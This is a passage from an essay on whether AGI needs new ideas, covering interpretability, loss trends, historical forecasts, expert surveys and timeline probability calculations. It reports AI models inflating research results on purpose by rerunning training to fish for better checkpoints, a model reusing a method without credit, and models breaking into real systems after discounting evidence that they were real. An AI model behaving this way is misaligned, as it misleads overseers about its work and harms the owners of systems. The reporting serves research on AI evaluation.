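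The ratio is as high as seven largely because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of about 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only three or four times that. An AI-written summary of METR's work, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten for the ratio, depending on how the trend is fitted. It also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though this is less clear, and that two broad indexes of capability show no matching jump. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

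The acceleration is evidence against the idea that pretraining had run out of room to improve, but it is much weaker evidence about whether general intelligence needs another breakthrough. Loss is an average over many predictions, most of them routine, so it could fall a lot without the model getting any better at identifying the one fact that matters. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

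### The search for an explanation

While some researchers were making models more capable, others were trying to find out how they work, a field called interpretability. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's research on this, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The field's most ambitious aim was to break a network into components that people can understand, and to describe how these together produce the model's behavior.

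On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

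Anthropic made its decision partly because of the difficulty, but also because its models had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating and their thinking was becoming harder to follow from what they write. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The announcement therefore doesn't show that a full account is impossible. But if capability had depended on a full account, progress should have stalled when the search for one did, and progress in 2026 was very rapid.

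Even a full account of one network might not be the theory Fodor wanted. An engineer could describe every valve and rod in a Newcomen engine without discovering what limits all heat engines. Similarly, researchers could trace how one model identified the bomb on the wagon and still not know what any system must do to find relevant facts.

### What a theory would add

Carnot's theory eventually told engineers something that no amount of tinkering could have. In its modern form, it says that

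maximum efficiency = 1 − T₂ ÷ T₁

where T₁ is the temperature at which heat enters the engine and T₂ the temperature at which it leaves, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, no engine can turn more than about 16% of the heat into work, however well someone makes the valves. Raising the steam to 180°C lifts the limit to about 31%. The theory covers engines that nobody has built yet, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed a new one.

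AI has nothing comparable for relevance. Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well, and Kaplan writes that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But they can't predict from it which abilities the model will have. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

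Testers can only try a sample of situations, and a model that passes every test may still rely on a shortcut that fails in another situation. Understanding even one mechanism can help testers find such failures. For example, once researchers had found the shortcut that some models use to track objects in boxes, they could write the question that led a model to leave the hat out of box 3.

A general theory would let developers do this for situations more important than those involving hats. They might also be able to tell whether more training could remove a weakness or whether they needed a different design. At present they mostly find out by paying to try. A theory could also guide them where success is hard to measure, as Fermi's calculations guided him before his pile produced any useful power. Without such a theory, Anthropic did not learn that its models would discount evidence that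 a computer system was real until the models had broken into some real systems.

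## Can the date of a breakthrough be forecast?

If developers can find out what a design can do only by building it, they can't calculate how much more they need to reach general intelligence. Forecasters have still tried to predict when it will arrive, mostly by extending trends or asking experts. They have been much better at predicting advances that only need more of what already exists than advances that need a new idea.

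### Trends in computing power and in ideas

Computing power is fairly easy to forecast. A company that wants a large data centre in 2029 has to order chips and arrange electricity years ahead, and there are so many orders that one cancellation hardly changes the total. The computing budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, they would be 69 times as large after three years. If growth slowed to 3.5-fold a year, they would reach that size four or five months later.

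Nobody can measure how close a theoretical idea is to completion. In 1980 Reiter had default logic and McCarthy had circumscription, and the logical frame problem looked close to solved. In 1986 Hanks and McDermott's Yale shooting problem made a solution look further away. Schubert published a solution in 1990, and Reiter another in 1991. A forecaster in 1986 would have had no measure of progress to extrapolate, and the mood among logicians would have misled him.

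Trends in performance include the effects of any ideas that arrive along the way, so a forecaster can extend them without predicting each breakthrough. METR's time horizons, for example, kept rising as developers switched to reasoning models. But extending such a trend assumes either that existing methods will be enough or that new ones will keep arriving at the old rate.

The forecaster also has to decide where on the curve the goal lies. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit they don't know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

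Small changes in such assumptions move the date a long way. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so growing from one hour to three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate, while growing to one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The group's full model has more parts than this calculation, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

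Forecasting from trends works well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for a set of tests related to AI research. Most of the methods that will matter in a year probably already exist in a laboratory.

### Simon, Rutherford and Szilard

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The basic search method was known by the late 1950s, and the machine that beat the champion used it to examine about 200 million positions a second. So Simon was wrong about chess largely because he misjudged computing power. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That forecast would have failed in 1985 even with unlimited hardware, because nobody yet knew how to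 write the programs.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards, while walking in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain it. He had thought harder about that question than anyone else, but he tried several elements without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it. In Berlin that same week, Hahn and Strassmann had found evidence of fission in uranium. Once physicists knew about fission, most of the remaining work was measurement and engineering, and Fermi's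 pile was running within four years.

People remember such stories because the forecasts failed so badly, so we can't judge from them how forecasters usually do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One uncharitable explanation is that forecasters choose dates about 20 years away because that is soon enough to excite people but too far off for anyone to check later.

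Armstrong and Sotala also reported, on the basis of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. They mistook a column recording how someone had arrived at a prediction for one recording whether that person was an expert. They acknowledged the mistake when the research project AI Impacts pointed it out. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

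### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has also run the largest surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from 2016 and 2022, so the answers are easy to compare. The surveys asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when all occupations would be fully automatable:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for all occupations |
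|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

The gap between the two right-hand columns is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports dates 69 years apart for these two milestones. A respondent with a settled view of what AI still lacks wouldn't change the date by 69 years because of the wording. The surveys are better evidence of how researchers' expectations are moving than of when the milestones will be reached.

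The newest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, took place in December 2024. Its respondents were still far too cautious about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

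Todd compared many forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most had predicted slower progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but came closer than most. Adding a few decades to every forecast because Simon's had failed would have made predictions for this period very inaccurate.

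Forecasts still disagree widely, partly because people mean different things by AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares two. A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In his *State of AI Report*, published that October, the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but it's hard to see how he will grade this one without a definition.

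### The odds on a long search

One way to estimate when an idea will arrive uses only how long people have been looking for it. Suppose the search has lasted T years, and we have no reason to think that we are especially near its beginning or its end. Then the fraction of the whole search that is already over could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The idea arrives within the next t years if that fraction is at least T/(T + t), so

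P(the idea arrives within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

McCarthy and Hayes published their paper in 1969, 57 years ago. If people have been looking for a theory of relevance since then, the chance that someone finds one in the next ten years is 10/67, or about 15%. The chance that someone finds one in the next 57 years is 50%.

This has the attraction of needing no opinion about AI at all, but it does need a starting date, and there are several reasonable ones:

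| Start of the search | Years so far | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence | 76 | 12% |
| McCarthy and Hayes, 1969 | 57 | 15% |
| Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind*, 1983 | 43 | 19% |
| Networks learn to classify photographs, 2012 | 14 | 42% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 53% |

If the missing idea is a general theory of how minds work out what is relevant, 1950 or 1969 is a reasonable start date for the search. If it is a fix for a particular weakness of large language models, the search can't have started before those models existed. People disagree about what is missing, and a forecaster can get anything from 12% to 53% depending on how they describe it.

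Counting years also gives a year in 1970, when a handful of people worked on the problem, the same weight as a year now, when many thousands work on AI. We could count effort instead. If, for illustration, effort has always doubled every seven years and continues to, the next ten years will contain about 1.7 times as much work as the entire past, and the same reasoning gives a chance of 1.7/2.7, or 63%. But extra people help only if they work on the right problems, and most people now working on AI aren't looking for a theory of relevance.

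The rule can be compared with one completed search, the one for a solution to the logical frame problem, which took about 22 years, from 1969 to Reiter's paper in 1991. In 1981 the rule would have given a 45% chance of a solution within ten years, which was a good forecast. In 1990, after 21 years of failure, it would have given less than a 5% chance for the following year. The rule gives a lower chance for the next year the longer a search goes on, so it can't be used to tell when a solution is close.

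### Several missing ideas, or none

Hassabis has said that one or two big innovations may be needed, and others would name more. Suppose that each missing idea takes ten years to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up at any moment until it does. The chance of finding a single one within t years is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

which is 63% for ten years. If three are needed, and nobody can start looking for one until the one before it has turned up, the chance of having all three within t years is

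P = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/10

For ten years, x is 1 and the chance is only 8%. The average wait for all three is 30 years.

Researchers might be able to look for all three ideas at once. Each search then has a 63% chance of success within ten years, so the chance that all of them succeed is 0.63³, or 25%. If researchers have to find the ideas in sequence but find them twice as fast, x is 2 and the chance is 32%. None of these inputs was measured, but the calculation shows how much the chance depends on the number of missing ideas and on whether they have to be found in sequence.

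It also assumes that something is missing. Let p be the probability that existing methods are enough, and suppose that in that case more scaling would produce general intelligence within ten years. Let q be the chance of finding all the missing ideas in time if they are needed. The overall chance is

p + (1 − p) × q

Here are the results for the three values of q above:

| Probability that no new idea is needed | In sequence | In parallel | In sequence, twice as fast |
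|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| 30% | 36% | 48% | 53% |
| 50% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| 80% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

For someone who is sure that ideas are missing, doubling the pace at which researchers find them raises the chance from 8% to 32%. For someone who thinks there is an even chance that none is missing, the same doubling raises it only from 54% to 66%. Raising p from 10% to 50% has a larger effect than either doubling, adding 37 percentage points in the first column.

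So a forecast like this depends mostly on p, which is a judgement about the present. Most of the researchers who answered the AAAI's 2025 survey would presumably have given p a low value, but they hadn't seen the models of 2026. The last necessary idea may already have arrived without anyone being sure of it. Brockman believes it arrived with reasoning models.

### Whether AI will find the ideas

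The column for a doubled pace describes a real possibility, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, the average of ten years per idea will no longer apply, since at best it describes human researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new training method. Epoch chose a method that people had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

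Neither came close. A generous assessment credited Sol's method with 35% of SDPO's improvement, but the method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that used such models for research would have to check everything they reported, so it would save less time than it hoped.

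Newer models whose training data apparently included SDPO still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. The models evidently had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

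This is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't do the whole job, but it may overstate the gap between models and people. SDPO is an idea that worked, and researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. Most people given the same budget and instructions would probably also have failed to invent anything as good. The evidence also comes from a single invention. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. In mathematics, where a finished proof is easy to check, a model has already supplied the main ideas for a major result.

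A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a similar impression. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, people contributed the deep ideas, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting the network's weights that cut training time by 21% in October 2024. AI systems helped with four of the recent improvements. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents lack creativity and judgement, and that even if they acquired both, the supply of chips or the need for real-world experiments could slow progress.

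OpenAI's own reports are more optimistic, but they measure something else. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

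Those days went mostly to writing code, fixing problems and monitoring training runs. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these figures do, because work that agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

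*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. It also cites OpenAI's November update, which said that some of the company's researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and quotes the company's statement that "humans are still central to AI development".

How far this brings a breakthrough closer depends on what is holding it up. Suppose that 80% of the time it takes to try out an idea goes on engineering, and that agents make the engineering ten times faster. The remaining 20% takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes

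1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6 times as fast

and it could never become more than five times as fast, however good the agents were at engineering. If researchers already have a long list of promising ideas and no time to test them, this would help enormously. If the right idea isn't on anyone's list, they will only get through the wrong ones sooner.

### Dates that moved in 2026

Demis Hassabis changed his forecast for AGI several times within a year. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought it might be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he said 2030 or possibly earlier, and in October he said 2028 or 2029. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) describes the last change as a move from "three to five years" to "two to three". It reports that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind,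 which is a demanding standard, so the earlier date doesn't result from a loose definition.

The middle of his range moved from about 2033 to about the start of 2029 in ten months. If he had learned nothing new, the expected wait would have shrunk by ten months, but it shrank by about five years. In June he gave his estimate of three to five years a one-year margin of error, and by October the middle of the range had moved by slightly more than a year.

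His reasons include progress with autonomous agents, but in April he still named continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems, and 24matins reports no announcement of a solution since. He seems to expect the missing innovations to arrive on schedule. He also admits to speaking more urgently to get governments and economists to take AGI seriously, so his public dates may be meant to persuade as well as to state what he believes.

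The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. The scenario it published in April 2025 had AI automating its own research in 2027. In January 2026 Kokotajlo put his median for AGI at 2034, as Voss reports, because progress was slower than in the scenario. He gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%.

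In November the group reversed its position. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone, with no human researchers, than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

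The group made the change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and his co-authors worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors.

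If the search for ideas went 1.7 times as fast as before, the chance of finding three in sequence within ten years would rise from 8% to 24%. But METR's estimate covers all progress, including a great deal of engineering, so the search for ideas may have sped up less. METR expects the pace to keep increasing, since each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that this loop is strong enough to sustain itself. He estimated in September that it would have to be five to ten times stronger, which corresponds to a k of between 0.1 and 0.2 in a nuclear pile. Each unit of progress would set off at most another 0.2, which would set off 0.04, and so on, for a total of at most 1.25. AI would then speed up its own development by at most a quarter before the effect died out. The speed-up that the AI Futures Project infers from METR's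 estimate is already well above that, though METR's range is wide enough that Naam could still be right. He also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

Several of the group's methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they rely on much the same recent data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method extrapolates "research taste", roughly the ability to choose which ideas are worth trying. If taste improves steadily, a missing idea is no longer a special obstacle, because one can forecast when AI will be good enough to find it. The invention test is the most direct check on this so far, and the best model without prior knowledge of the answer got 15% of the way. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and extend the test. A few more results would give forecasters their first series of measurements for extrapolating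 AI's ability to find ideas.
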